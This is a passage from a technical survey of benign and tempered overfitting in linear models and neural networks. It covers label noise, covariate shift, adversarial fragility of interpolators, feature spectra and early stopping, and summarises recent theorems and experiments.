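This extension is heuristic, but a published theorem agrees with it under strong conditions. In *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Xu and Chen (2025) let each class have its own noise covariance and signal vector, and they do not flip labels. If the classes have equal size and share one covariance, their condition reduces to n|μ|⁴ ≫ tr Σ², where n is now the number of examples per class. They also require tr Σ to exceed n√(tr Σ²) by a logarithmic factor, so R₀ must be larger than n². No single noise direction may dominate, and the required number of filters grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest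 nonzero eigenvalue.

For linear classifiers, the condition that Tsigler and colleagues place on the length of the cluster centre also becomes n|μ|⁴ ≫ tr Σ² if the whole spectrum acts as a bulk. Hashimoto and colleagues similarly measure the dimension of uneven noise by tr Σ/√(tr Σ²), which is the square root of R₀.

The heuristic and the linear theory give different results once a few noise directions are strong. In the table, n = 1,000 and the noise has variance 1 in 10 million directions, plus a larger variance in one additional direction perpendicular to μ. The last two columns give the value that |μ|² must greatly exceed.

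| Variance of the added direction | Share of all noise variance | From tr Σ² | From the linear theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 330 | 190 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 3,200 | 300 |

A single direction with 1% of the noise variance raises the heuristic requirement 32-fold but the linear one only threefold. The linear theory treats this direction as a spike, which adds at most about 1/n to the noise error. The heuristic assumes that each example's noise coefficient grows independently, which is false when all the patches share a strong direction. Xu and Chen's theorem does not cover either row with an added direction, so it does not show which estimate is right for a ReLU network.

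### When memorised noise helps

If the noise covariance differs between classes, the noise patch carries information about the label. Let Σ_k be the noise covariance of class k. A new noise patch from class k overlaps the memorised patches of its own class by about √(tr Σ_k²) and those of class j by about √(tr Σ_kΣ_j). If the classes vary along different directions, the patch overlaps more with its own class. The overlaps have random signs, but ReLU discards the negative ones, so the filters of the correct class tend to respond more strongly. A linear model cannot use this difference, because a noise patch and its negative are equally likely.

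Xu and Chen prove that this can produce accurate predictions even when the signal is too weak. The error bound depends on the ratio

Γ = n_k·tr Σ_k² / (n_j·tr Σ_kΣ_j),

where n_k is the number of training examples in class k. The bound is a sum of terms exp(−cL²Γ) over the other classes, and it covers only inputs whose noise patch produces a response in the correct class's filters at least of order L times the typical size. The authors call these inputs long-tailed and associate them with atypical examples. But the definition refers to the trained network, so the theorem does not say how common such inputs are. If both the signal and Γ are too small, the error stays above a constant.

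The ratio may also explain why a large class can harm a small one, as earlier experiments had found. Adding examples to class j lowers Γ for class k, which raises the upper bound on class k's error. The theorem does not prove that the error itself rises.

In their synthetic experiments, Xu and Chen used five classes, 1,000 dimensions and 100 examples per class. With a large Γ, a network of 100 neurons came close to the best possible accuracy even when the signal strength was nearly zero. When only the noise was informative, accuracy hardly changed with the size of the training set, as the theorem predicts for balanced classes. When the network relied on the signal, accuracy rose with more data. They increased Γ by enlarging a single eigenvalue of each class's noise. The theorem's conditions exclude such a dominant direction, and its condition that patches be nearly perpendicular also fails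 in 1,000 dimensions with 500 examples. The experiments therefore show the effect in a case the proof does not cover, where each class in effect has its own spike.

They also found that the variation within MNIST classes gives large values of Γ. They scored each image by how much its removal would lower tr Σ_k² for its class. Scrawled digits in MNIST and hard-to-recognise objects in CIFAR-10 scored high. Removing high-scoring images before training reduced the test accuracy of two standard image networks more than removing the same share of low-scoring ones. This fits the theory, but atypical images might matter for other reasons, such as showing rare variants of the object.

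### Flipping labels during training

If the noise patches are uninformative and the signal is weak, changing the training procedure can still help. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the inputs of Cao and colleagues, with correct labels and the activation max(0, z)². The signal and noise coefficients then both grow exponentially at first, at rates proportional to |μ|² and σ_p²d/n respectively. If n·SNR² is well below 1, the noise coefficients grow faster. The paper proves that ordinary gradient descent then fits the training data but has a test error of at least 24%.

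The paper's remedy is to flip each training label with a small probability a, drawn afresh at every step. The test error is then at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) for a constant C, so it vanishes when d is much larger than n². The flips limit memorisation because, under the logistic loss, ordinary steps hardly change the network's output on an example it already fits confidently, while an occasional step with a flipped label pushes that output strongly in the opposite direction. The two effects balance on average when yᵢf(xᵢ) = ln((1 − a)/a), or about 2.2 for a = 10%. The paper proves that the noise coefficients stay below a constant while the signal coefficient keeps growing.

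With label-noise training, the training loss also stays above a constant, so the method avoids harmful overfitting instead of making overfitting benign. It needs more steps to reach good test performance than ordinary training needs to fit the data. In an experiment on part of CIFAR-10, the researchers added noise to the fine detail of the images and trained VGG-16, a deep image network. Label-noise training gave higher test accuracy than ordinary training, and the gap widened as they added more noise to the images.

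The result of Kou and colleagues implies that ordinary training of a ReLU network already succeeds in part of this range, when n|μ|⁴ is well above σ_p⁴d. The failure of ordinary training that Huang and colleagues repair therefore depends partly on the squared activation. They expect a network with this activation to behave like a ReLU network in which both layers are trained. If they are right, theorems about ReLU networks in which only the first layer is trained may predict success where training both layers would fail.

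### A target that no linear model can learn

In most of these two-class models, a linear classifier would do as well as a network. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) uses a target on which a linear classifier does worse. The signal patch is ±(a + b) for class +1 and ±(a − b) for class −1, where a and b are perpendicular vectors. An input and its negative are equally likely and have the same label. A linear classifier without an intercept gives them opposite answers, so its accuracy is exactly 50%.

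A ReLU network can assign different filters to a + b and −(a + b), and in effect learn four signals instead of one. Meng and colleagues prove that its threshold for benign overfitting again depends on how n|μ|⁴ compares with σ_p⁴d, with flipped labels and d larger than n². The main theorem requires the cosine of the angle between a + b and a − b to be below 1/2, so the squared lengths of a and b must differ by less than a factor of three. A separate result covers cases where a + b and a − b are closer to parallel.

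The threshold therefore does not depend on the target being linear. But all these theorems assume that a few fixed signal vectors recur exactly in many training examples, and that only the first layer of a two-layer network is trained. Cao et al., Kou et al. and Karhadkar et al. all leave deeper networks to future work.

### Spikes that training creates

Training can also produce a strong signal direction that was not built into the inputs. In a two-layer network f(x) = ζᵀφ(Wᵀx), ζ holds the outer weights and φ(Wᵀx) is the list of features. To a first approximation, one gradient step on W from a random start moves every neuron's weights along the same direction, v = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)/n, which is the correlation between inputs and labels. Neuron j moves by an amount proportional to its outer weight ζⱼ.

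Each feature therefore gains a term proportional to ζⱼ(v·x). These terms vary together because every neuron shares the same v·x, so the feature covariance gains one large eigenvalue with eigenvector ζ. The coordinate v·x is correlated with the label.

Larger steps create more spikes, because higher powers of v·x also become strong. Moniri and colleagues found the exact pattern in 2023 when the input dimension and the numbers of neurons and examples grow in proportion, as Li and Sonthalia recount in *Generalization for Least Squares Regression with Simple Spiked Covariances* (2024). With a step size of n^α, there is one spike for α between 0 and 1/4, two for α between 1/4 and 1/3, and ℓ for α between (ℓ − 1)/(2ℓ) and ℓ/(2ℓ + 2). Ba and colleagues showed in 2022 that after a single large enough step, a network can outperform one with random first-layer weights.

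The spike mainly reduces the signal error. If it lies far above the effective ridge, fitting the outer weights recovers almost all of the target's component along it. How much this helps depends on how well v matches the target. For isotropic inputs and a linear target with coefficients β, the squared cosine of the angle between v and β is about

|β|² / [|β|² + (|β|² + σ²)·d/n].

With |β|² = σ² = 1, this is 0.83 when there are ten examples per input dimension and 0.33 when n = d. The rest of v is random error from the finite sample, part of it from label noise.

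The noise error rises slightly. Li and Sonthalia calculated it for a random bulk plus one independent spike. When the spike has as much variance as the whole bulk, their general theorem gives a noise error of about

σ²[1/(c − 1) + 1/n],

where c is the number of features per example. The term σ²/n is the usual cost of estimating one more coefficient. (A simplified formula in the paper makes this term depend on the scale of the inputs, but rescaling them cannot change the noise error.) In their simulation with 5,000 features and σ² = 25, the formula gives 0.51 from the bulk and 0.25 from the spike at n = 100. The spike matters there because the bulk contributes so little.

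In a real network the spike and the bulk are not independent, because both are functions of the same inputs. Li and Sonthalia acknowledge that this difference is significant. In their analysis, Moniri and colleagues fit the outer weights on new examples. If the network reused the examples from the first step, their label noise would already be in the direction v, and these formulas would not apply.

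To test the effect on the noise error directly, Laitinen Imanov and colleagues took one gradient step in a network with 128 inputs and 1,024 neurons, then fitted pure noise on 256 new examples. The gradient was almost exactly rank one, with a second singular value 1.9% as large as the first. The step changed the feature covariance by up to 115 times its original size, measured by the largest eigenvalue. By the standard risk formula, the share D/n, which determines the noise error, moved by at most 0.034 and stayed near 0.5, so the noise error remained about as large as σ². With only four features per example, the bulk is too small to absorb the noise, even with an added spike.

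The simulations agreed with the formula for all but the largest step, 8√N for N neurons. There the simulated share was 0.65 instead of the predicted 0.50, which nearly doubles the noise error, from about 1.0σ² to 1.9σ². The researchers attribute the gap to the tanh activation function, which had saturated and made the features far from Gaussian.

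## Shifted, perturbed and heavy-tailed inputs

A model that overfits benignly still contains the label noise, in its coefficients along the bulk directions. The noise does little harm only because an ordinary test input has small, random coordinates along those directions.

When the interpolator learns the spikes well, the bulk fits little besides label noise, and its coefficients have a squared length of about

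nσ²/T = σ²/κ.

In the running example with ε = 0.0001, the noise coefficient vector has squared length about 100, so its length is about 10, while the true coefficient vector has length 1 if |β|² = 1. Learning the signal well requires a small κ, which also makes the noise coefficients long. At ε = 0.01 their squared length would be only about 1, but the interpolator would shrink each spike coefficient by half.

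The same relation holds for other norms. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* derives a bulk norm of about σ√n divided by the average dual norm of a bulk vector. In the Euclidean case, this average is about √T. For Gaussian inputs, *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) gives a matching upper bound on the norm of the whole interpolator, which is about the bulk norm plus the norm of β.

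Let g be the unit vector along the noise coefficients. An ordinary test input has a standard deviation of √ε = 0.01 along g, so the stored noise moves its prediction by about 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Shifting the input by 0.1 along g moves the prediction by 1, a full standard deviation of the label noise. This shift is small compared with the typical bulk vector's length of about 3, but it is ten standard deviations along g, so ordinary inputs almost never vary that much in this direction. A shift of the same length in a random direction would move the prediction by only about 0.003.

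A change in the test distribution can have the same effect as a perturbation aimed at g. If the bulk eigenvalues are a hundred times larger at test time, the standard deviation along g rises to 0.1 and the bulk's noise error rises from 0.01 to about 1, even though each bulk direction still has only a hundredth of the variance of a spike.

### Test inputs with a different covariance

Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, worked out the general rule. They assume that the training covariance has a bulk of the kind Bartlett and colleagues require, and that the rescaled inputs have independent sub-Gaussian coordinates. The test covariance must have the same eigenvectors, but its eigenvalues can be anything. The noise error then keeps its usual form, except that the ratio of test to training eigenvalue multiplies each direction's contribution.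 If the shift multiplies every spike eigenvalue by s and every bulk eigenvalue by b, the noise error is, up to constants,

σ²(s·k/n + b·n/R_k).

A shift that shrinks both groups of eigenvalues helps, and one that enlarges both hurts. When s and b lie on opposite sides of 1, the result depends on the number of bulk directions. If the spike eigenvalues double and the bulk eigenvalues fall to a tenth, the noise error rises from 0.020 to 0.021 with the 100,000 bulk directions of the running example. With only 10,000, it falls from 0.11 to 0.03, because the bulk contributes most of the error before the shift.

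Mallinar and colleagues simulated this shift with 60 training examples, ten spikes of eigenvalue 1 and bulk eigenvalues of one millionth. The shift lowered the excess risk when the dimension was just above 60 and raised it at much higher dimensions. According to their formula, the effect reverses at a few hundred dimensions. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington had earlier linked greater total variance at test time to greater error, in a setting where n and d grow in proportion. The simulation contains a counterexample, since the shift nearly doubles the total variance but still lowers the excess risk near d = n.

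The noise error still vanishes under a shift if s grows more slowly than n/k and b more slowly than R_k/n. Mallinar and colleagues conclude that more overparameterisation makes the interpolator more robust to shifts in the bulk, but not to shifts in the spikes. This holds for relative changes in the eigenvalues. If the test variance per bulk direction is instead a fixed number v, the bulk's noise error is v times the squared length of the noise coefficients, or vnσ²/T, and spreading the same trace T over more directions does not reduce it.

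The researchers ran a test on real images, fitting linear interpolators to a two-class version of CIFAR-10 and measuring their accuracy on blurred and noisy copies of the test images. Blur, which reduces the variance of the inputs, improved accuracy over the original test images. Pixel noise, which raises the variance in the weak directions, lowered it. When they applied both, accuracy still improved with many dimensions per example, but with fewer, even a little added noise did harm. These images satisfy neither the shared-eigenvector assumption nor the linear model for the labels, so the rule appears to hold somewhat beyond the conditions assumed in its proof.

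Three-layer ReLU networks, trained on synthetic data to a training loss below 0.000005, followed the linear theory's predictions about which shifts help or hurt only when the input dimension d exceeded the number of examples n. With d below n, both kinds of shift made predictions worse, although the one predicted to help did less damage, and the width of the network made no difference. ResNets trained to fit all of CIFAR-10, which has far more images than input dimensions, also did worse on both blurred and noisy images.

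*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an upper bound that allows any test covariance, including one that does not share eigenvectors with the training covariance. For a flat training bulk, the factor b becomes the ratio of the test inputs' total bulk variance to the training inputs' total. How the test variance is distributed within the bulk does not affect the noise error. In the running example, the average noise error would be the same even if all of the test inputs' bulk variance lay in one direction, giving that direction ten times the variance of a spike. This is because the noise coefficients point in a nearly random direction across 100,000 dimensions, so they have only a tiny component along any direction fixed in advance.

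Tang and colleagues also improved the upper bound on the signal error. When there is no shift, their bound reduces to that of Tsigler and Bartlett, while the bound of Mallinar and colleagues is looser.

If the test variance in the bulk is large, principal component regression does better than ridge regression. It estimates the k leading directions, regresses the labels on them and sets every other coefficient to zero. Tang and colleagues analyse a version that uses half of the data for each step. They compare it with ridge regression on a problem where the training covariance has a few spikes of eigenvalue 1 and about √n weak directions of eigenvalue about 1/√n, while all test eigenvalues equal 1. No positive ridge penalty can bring the excess risk below order 1/√n, but principal component regression achieves order 1/n. In their simulation with ten spikes, the error fell as n^(−0.48) for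 the best ridge penalty and as n^(−0.99) for principal component regression.

Their example has fewer dimensions than samples, so it compares regularised methods and is not a case of benign overfitting. But the same contrast appears in the running example. After the bulk eigenvalues rise a hundredfold, the interpolator's excess risk is about 1, while standard formulas for sample eigenvectors give principal component regression an excess risk of about 0.02 with or without the shift. Principal component regression does this well only if the spikes stand out clearly from the bulk, the signal lies in them, and the user chooses k correctly.

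### Perturbations aimed at the fitted noise

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied an adversary who may move each test input by any vector of length up to α. They compare the prediction at the moved input with the true function at the original one. The worst move points along the fitted coefficients β̂, or directly against them, and changes the prediction by α|β̂|. The resulting adversarial risk is therefore at least

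α²|β̂|² + excess risk,

and at most twice this sum.

They then prove that the average of |β̂|² is at least of order nσ²/T. If the conditions for benign overfitting hold and σ² is much larger than κ, then as n grows, the excess risk tends to zero but the adversarial risk tends to infinity for every fixed α > 0. The true function is not fragile in this way, because its coefficients have bounded length. In the running example with α = 0.1 and |β|² = 1, the interpolator has an adversarial risk of about 1.3 and an ordinary excess risk of 0.02, while the true coefficients have an adversarial risk of 0.01.

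Label noise causes the damage. Without it, the interpolator is a projection of β, so it is never longer than β. Hao and Zhang also extend the result to two-layer ReLU networks that stay close to their random starting weights, provided that there are more input dimensions than examples and the width is far greater than the square of the input dimension. The theorem is less informative about accidental errors than about deliberate ones, because a fixed α spans more and more standard deviations along g as the bulk eigenvalues shrink.

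An explicit ridge penalty shrinks the noise coefficients, but it also shrinks the signal. Hao and Zhang prove that in some problems no penalty gives both a bounded adversarial risk and an excess risk that falls about as fast as the interpolator's. The result requires the eigenvalues and the true coefficients to decay slowly, and the noise not to be too large. They acknowledge that if either the eigenvalues or the coefficients decay quickly, a model that uses only the leading directions can do well on both risks.

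The running example is of that easier kind. A ridge penalty of 90 raises the total penalty on the spikes from 10 to 100. It reduces the squared length of the noise coefficients from about 100 to about 1 and the adversarial risk at α = 0.1 from about 1.3 to 0.06. The ordinary excess risk falls slightly, from 0.020 to 0.017. The fit now leaves about 90% of each label error unfitted. So with a clear gap between spikes and bulk, the fragility comes from interpolating, and a modest penalty removes most of it.

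Classification can tolerate more perturbation. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved that linear classifiers trained on adversarially perturbed inputs from two sub-Gaussian clusters can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible ordinary and adversarial risks, provided the perturbations are moderate. Hao and Zhang consider this consistent with their own theorem because they read the result as applying when label noise is low.

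The earlier table for isotropic clusters shows how the two results fit together, although its classifiers had no adversarial training. For these clusters, z is also the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class at a cluster centre. When the clusters are farthest apart, fitting the flipped labels cuts z from 99 to 13, but an adversary still needs a perturbation of that length to change the prediction at a centre.

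### Heavy tails and unlucky training sets

Heavy-tailed inputs, which occasionally take extreme values, do less harm than the proofs for Gaussian data might suggest. *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property* proves the same rate of convergence as in the Gaussian case when the inputs have only about log n finite moments and the label noise has slightly more than four. Very long training inputs even help in one respect, because fitting a residual eᵢ takes coefficients of squared length about eᵢ²/|uᵢ|², which is smaller when the input's bulk part uᵢ is longer. At test time, long inputs do harm, since a bulk part ten times as long as usual picks up ten times as much of the noise stored in the coefficients.

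Even light-tailed inputs can produce a rare, very bad training set. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, analysed this for inputs with equal eigenvalues. For a given training set, the noise error is then σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, which equals

σ²(1/D₁² + … + 1/Dₙ²),

where Dᵢ is the distance from training input i to the span of the others. If one input is nearly a combination of the others, its distance is close to zero and the error is enormous. The reason is that the fit has to use huge coefficients to give nearly dependent inputs their different noisy labels.

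The chance that an input lies close to the span of the others depends on the number of dimensions outside that span, d − n + 1. When n and d are fixed, the probability that the noise error exceeds a large value x falls as x^(−(d−n+1)/2). With n = 6 and d = 9, for example, the average noise error is 3σ², but its variance across training sets is infinite. Zhu and Lu simulated 200,000 matrices for each of several sizes. For Gaussian inputs with six examples and 6, 7, 9 or 11 dimensions, the fitted exponents were −0.495, −1.014, −2.105 and −3.290, against predicted values of −0.5, −1, −2 and −3. In the most extreme cases, nearly all of the error came from the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ.

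When d = cn and n grows, the probability that the risk exceeds its typical value by any fixed amount is about exp(−(c − 1)n ln n/2). With a fixed ridge penalty, this probability is far smaller, of order exp(−Cn²) for some constant C. No other interpolator avoids the problem, because the lower bound that Muthukumar and colleagues derived for all interpolators contains the same matrix inverse.

The word "fragile" in the paper's title fits only problems where d is close to n. With n = 100 and d = 200, the leading term of the formula gives a probability of about 10^(−100), and benign overfitting needs many more than two dimensions per example. The theorem does not cover spiked covariances, but by the same argument, a bulk with many more than n directions of similar size leaves every training input far from the span of the others. The risk averaged over training sets is therefore a good guide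 to the risk for a single one.

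## Label noise and measured spectra in trained networks

The last hidden layer of a trained network turns each input into features, and a linear readout turns the features into an answer. If we freeze the features and fit only a new readout, the problem is linear again, and we can measure the covariance of the features. Training the whole network is different because the features change while the network fits the noise.

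### Linear probes with noisy labels

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, fitted such readouts, called linear probes, to frozen features from three image networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, mislabelled a fraction of them, and trained a logistic regression with the software's default penalty. They then repeated the fit on only the leading principal components of the features, from two components up to all 512 or 1,280. Principal component analysis ignores the labels, so each step only adds directions of lower variance.

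The probes did best with all or nearly all the directions when the labels were correct, and with about 40 to 60 directions when 40% of the labels were wrong. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images, averaged over three random seeds.

| Network | Features | All directions, correct labels | All directions, 40% wrong | Best rank, 40% wrong | Gain over all directions | Gain with random directions |
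|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 82.6% | 64.0% | 76.7% | 12.7 points | 7.1 points |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 80.7% | 60.4% | 73.2% | 12.8 points | 6.7 points |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,280 | 88.8% | 49.0% | 85.0% | 36.0 points | 27.0 points |

The last column comes from a control in which Wang and Zhang projected the features onto random directions instead of the leading ones. Random directions recovered 40% to 75% of the gain, so much of the improvement comes from fitting fewer coefficients. The rest depends on using the leading directions. The first 40 components contain at least 98.5% of the separation between the class averages, so dropping the others loses little signal.

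In a second control, Wang and Zhang set aside 1,000 correctly labelled images to tune the penalty. A probe on all the features with a tuned penalty then beat the best tuned combination of rank and penalty in all six noisy settings, by 0.6 to 2.7 points. For EfficientNet-B0 at 40% noise, tuning the penalty raised accuracy from 50.2% to 85.9%. Wang and Zhang therefore recommend the sweep as a diagnostic, not as a training method.

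The effect is weaker on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The full set of ResNet-18 features was best at 20% noise, and truncation gained only 1.7 points at 40% and 4.6 points at 80%. When part of the network was also trained on noisy CIFAR-100 labels, probes on its features did best at high or full rank. This was tested with only one training recipe, but it suggests that the benefit of truncation may not carry over to networks that learn from the noisy labels themselves.

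### A bulk that is too small and too uneven

Benign overfitting requires the effective rank R_k of the bulk to be much larger than n. Here n is 5,000, and there are at most 1,280 directions. A linear function of so few features cannot match 5,000 arbitrary numbers, so these probes overfit without interpolating.

The bulk is also uneven. In the ResNet-18 features, the first 60 components hold 70.8% of the variance and the first 205 hold 90%. These two figures imply that R₆₀ is at most about 300, whatever the individual eigenvalues are, although 452 directions remain after the first 60. The same calculation for EfficientNet-B0 gives at most about 640 out of 1,220. Even with few enough examples for an exact fit, the noise in EfficientNet-B0 would spread over at most about half the available directions.

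Ordinary least squares gives a rough idea of how the harm from label noise grows with the number of features. With d features, n > d examples and Gaussian inputs, label noise of variance σ² adds an average error of σ²d/(n − d − 1). For n = 5,000 this is 0.008σ² with 40 features, 0.11σ² with 512 and 0.34σ² with 1,280. Logistic regression is a different procedure, but the order agrees with the table, where the network with the most features lost the most accuracy.

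An explicit penalty acts like the large, flat bulk that the features lack. It also shrinks the weak directions gradually instead of removing them, which probably explains why the tuned probe beats truncation.

### How fast the eigenvalues of learned features decay

Measured spectra of learned features usually look like power laws, with the i-th eigenvalue roughly proportional to i^(−α). Some of this comes from the data. According to *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026), the covariance spectrum of natural images is close to a power law, and so is the spectrum at every layer of a random network, with decay that flattens slowly with depth.

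*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports exponents of about 1.2 to 1.3 for the activations in transformers, the networks behind language models. The exponent is higher in deeper layers and falls during training. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) fits power laws to the feed-forward layers and calculates that an exponent of 1.5 or more puts over 90% of the variance in the top tenth of the directions.

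Text-retrieval systems, which represent each document as a list of numbers, also have steep spectra. *More Than Efficiency* (2026) found that the spectra were nearly straight lines on logarithmic axes across datasets, but cautions that the fitted exponent depends on where the tail begins and how the researcher normalises the data. For Wang and Zhang's image features, the shares of variance given above match power laws with exponents between about 1.0 and 1.1.

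*Reading Between the Layers* (2026) compared the layers of language models and found that how far a layer's spectrum departed from a pure power law was a better guide to the layer's quality than the power-law exponent.

An exponent above 1 predicts tempered overfitting for a linear readout, with a noise error of (α − 1)σ², or 0.2σ² to 0.3σ² for the transformer exponents. That limit assumes infinitely many features. If the spectrum stops at d features, the integration by parts that gave (α − 1)σ² leaves a boundary term, and the result becomes

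noise error ≈ σ²[α/(1 − u) − 1], with u = d·s(d)/n,

where s(d) is the learned fraction of the last direction. For α = 1.25, solving for κ gives the following values.

| Features per example | Noise error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46σ² |
| 10 | 0.52σ² |
| 100 | 0.34σ² |
| No limit | 0.25σ² |

A layer with 4,096 features has ten features per example only if the readout trains on about 400 examples. With more than 4,096 examples, the readout generally cannot interpolate, so the three regimes do not apply.

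The observed errors agree with this prediction only loosely. Label noise clearly harms Wang and Zhang's probes, but they did not interpolate. The random-feature experiment by Laitinen Imanov and colleagues is a closer test because its fits were exact, and their noise error was about 1.3σ². But the experiment used random features rather than learned ones, and it used a single sample size, which is not enough to establish a limit.

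Training can also change the exponent. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (Nakamuta and Teramae, 2026) gives an exact solution for the training of a wide two-layer linear network. The input eigenvalues decay with exponent α, and the target's strength along the same directions decays with exponent β. While the network learns a direction, the local exponent of its features rises from α towards 3α + β. It then settles at α + β/2 if both layers learn, or at α + β if mainly the first layer does. If the weights stay close to their starting values, the exponent remains α.

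Steeper decay would make a linear readout more sensitive to noise, but the change affects only a finite range of directions. The far tail keeps exponent α, and for large n the effective ridge κ lies in that tail, so the noise error depends on the original exponent. The calculation also assumes as many outputs as inputs. A ten-class classifier would change few directions, which is closer to adding spikes than to changing the exponent.

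### Whole networks trained on flipped labels

Mallinar and colleagues trained a large image network, a Wide ResNet, on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals against vehicles). They flipped a share of the training labels, trained until the network fitted them all, and measured the error on correctly labelled test images. At every training size, the error grew with the share of flipped labels. As the training set grew, the test error approached a limit roughly equal to that share.

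The pattern also held for ten-class CIFAR-10 and for a much simpler problem, in which a three-layer network had to learn that every point on a sphere belongs to the same class, with some labels flipped. The network still made errors after fitting up to 360,000 examples. On pictures of the digits zero and one, Wide ResNets came close to zero error as the data grew when training stopped early, but not when they fitted every label. Mallinar and colleagues concluded that interpolating networks are tempered and early-stopped ones nearly benign. They acknowledge that their datasets were of moderate size at most.

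*Benign Overfitting in Classification* (Wen, Teng and Zhang, 2022) compared two standard image networks trained on the original labels. ResNet-18 fitted the CIFAR-10 training data without losing validation performance. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90, reached its best validation loss partway through and then got worse. The paper calls the first case benign, but its working definition requires only that performance does not drop while the model fits more training points. A model can meet that definition and still be far from the best possible error.

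Wen and colleagues suggest that the contrast arises because ImageNet contains wrong and ambiguous labels and because ResNet-50 has only about ten parameters per ImageNet image. They support this with a theorem about linear classifiers on two Gaussian clusters. If the number of dimensions is a fixed multiple of n, the interpolating classifier's error tends to zero when the labels are correct but stays above a positive constant when some are flipped.

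Wen and colleagues also flipped between 10% and 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels. Validation accuracy rose and then fell during training, and it fell more sharply with more noise. At 20% noise, they widened a Wide ResNet up to fourfold. The final accuracy improved with width, while the best accuracy during training hardly changed. These experiments support both proposed causes. But the theorem is about the number of input dimensions, while the experiments varied the number of parameters, and Wen and colleagues say the relation between the two is unclear.

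### Is early stopping still necessary?

More recent work suggests that the late loss of accuracy can disappear. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 2,800 pictures of each, plus 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels. They varied the architecture and used about 1, 10 or 100 parameters per example, with about 30 runs for each curve.

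In small and shallow networks, the test error on cats and dogs rose as the network memorised the cars. In larger and deeper networks it did not rise, and it was lowest after the network had fitted every car's random label. The result also held with a different loss, with data augmentation, with random-label fractions up to 80%, and when the cats and dogs had the random labels instead of the cars.

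The finding is about the course of training and does not establish benign overfitting. The plateau in test error varied substantially with the amount of data and the share of random labels. The networks also did not strictly interpolate, because their squared training error stayed above zero even after they classified every example correctly.

This is in some tension with Mallinar and colleagues, whose large networks did much better with early stopping. The tasks differ, since an early-stopped network makes almost no errors on the digits zero and one and so has more accuracy to lose. Wen and colleagues' widest network also had roughly 55 parameters per image, compared with about 440 for the same architecture in some of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's experiments. Neither difference fully explains the disagreement.

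Other results still point to tempered overfitting. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), an interpolating network trained on synthetic noisy data showed tempered overfitting, and it scored worse on the paper's information-theoretic measure with 4,096 examples than with 256. *Deep lifts* (2026) proves an upper bound on the error of networks trained with a fixed share of corrupted labels. The bound levels off above zero, which allows tempered overfitting but does not prove that it occurs, since the actual error could be lower.

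Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also analysed a kernel model in which the absence of late harm can be proved. A share ε of the labels is random and the others follow a linear rule. The kernel has a linear part, which learns the rule, and a higher-order part, which acts as a flat bulk. Let b be the strength of the higher-order part relative to the linear part. When n and the input dimension grow in proportion, training to interpolation gives the lowest test error along the way exactly when

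b ≥ π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

For ε = 20% the threshold is about 1.45. It equals the label variance that no linear rule can predict divided by the variance that one can, which is also the best ridge penalty in the model's units. At the threshold the bulk therefore supplies the right penalty, and no other kernel in the family beats the interpolator at any stopping time. Early stopping helps only if the bulk is weaker than this, but a stronger bulk makes the interpolator lose too much signal, so a model that never gets worse during training may have too much bulk. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not claim that real networks learn a representation of this kind.

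### Fisher effective rank

Some researchers look for the noise in the spectrum of the gradients instead of the features. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights, separately for each training example. Each gradient combines the example's features with its prediction error, which is the predicted class probabilities minus the label. They then take the eigenvalues of the covariance of these gradients, divide each by the total to get shares p₁, p₂, …, and define the Fisher effective rank as

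exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

This rank is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and m if it is spread equally over m directions. It measures how widely the errors spread at one moment of training, whereas r_k and R_k measure the bulk of the input covariance, so it cannot replace them in the formulas for noise error.

When the researchers trained networks on partly wrong labels, the Fisher effective rank rose while the network memorised those labels and fell afterwards. For ResNet-18 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, the rank peaked at 28.9 with correct labels, 62.7 with 20% wrong and 97.1 with 60% wrong. Bathula and Joshi explain the rise by showing that mislabelled examples can add variation in directions in which correctly labelled examples hardly vary.

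They also measured how much the rank drops when one example is removed. With half of the labels wrong, 95% of the hundred examples with the largest effect were mislabelled for ResNet-18, and 69% for a vision transformer. The figure was 94% on a version of CIFAR-10 with real human labelling mistakes, where about 40% of the labels were wrong. Correctly labelled examples that were difficult for the network had almost no effect on the rank, so the measure does not simply pick out hard examples.

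Fisher effective rank can therefore show that a network is memorising wrong labels, and the examples with the most extreme scores are good candidates for relabelling. It is less reliable at detecting wrong labels across the whole training set. Given one mislabelled and one correct example, it ranks the mislabelled one higher 60% to 81% of the time, depending on the network and dataset. Bathula and Joshi note that the training loss or the model's confidence can do better.

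The rank also does not indicate whether the memorised noise will harm predictions. It often began to rise before test accuracy fell, but Bathula and Joshi identified the start of the rise only after training, from the eventual peak. For the vision transformer, the lead time depended on the chosen thresholds. Bathula and Joshi therefore do not propose the rank as a rule for when to stop training.
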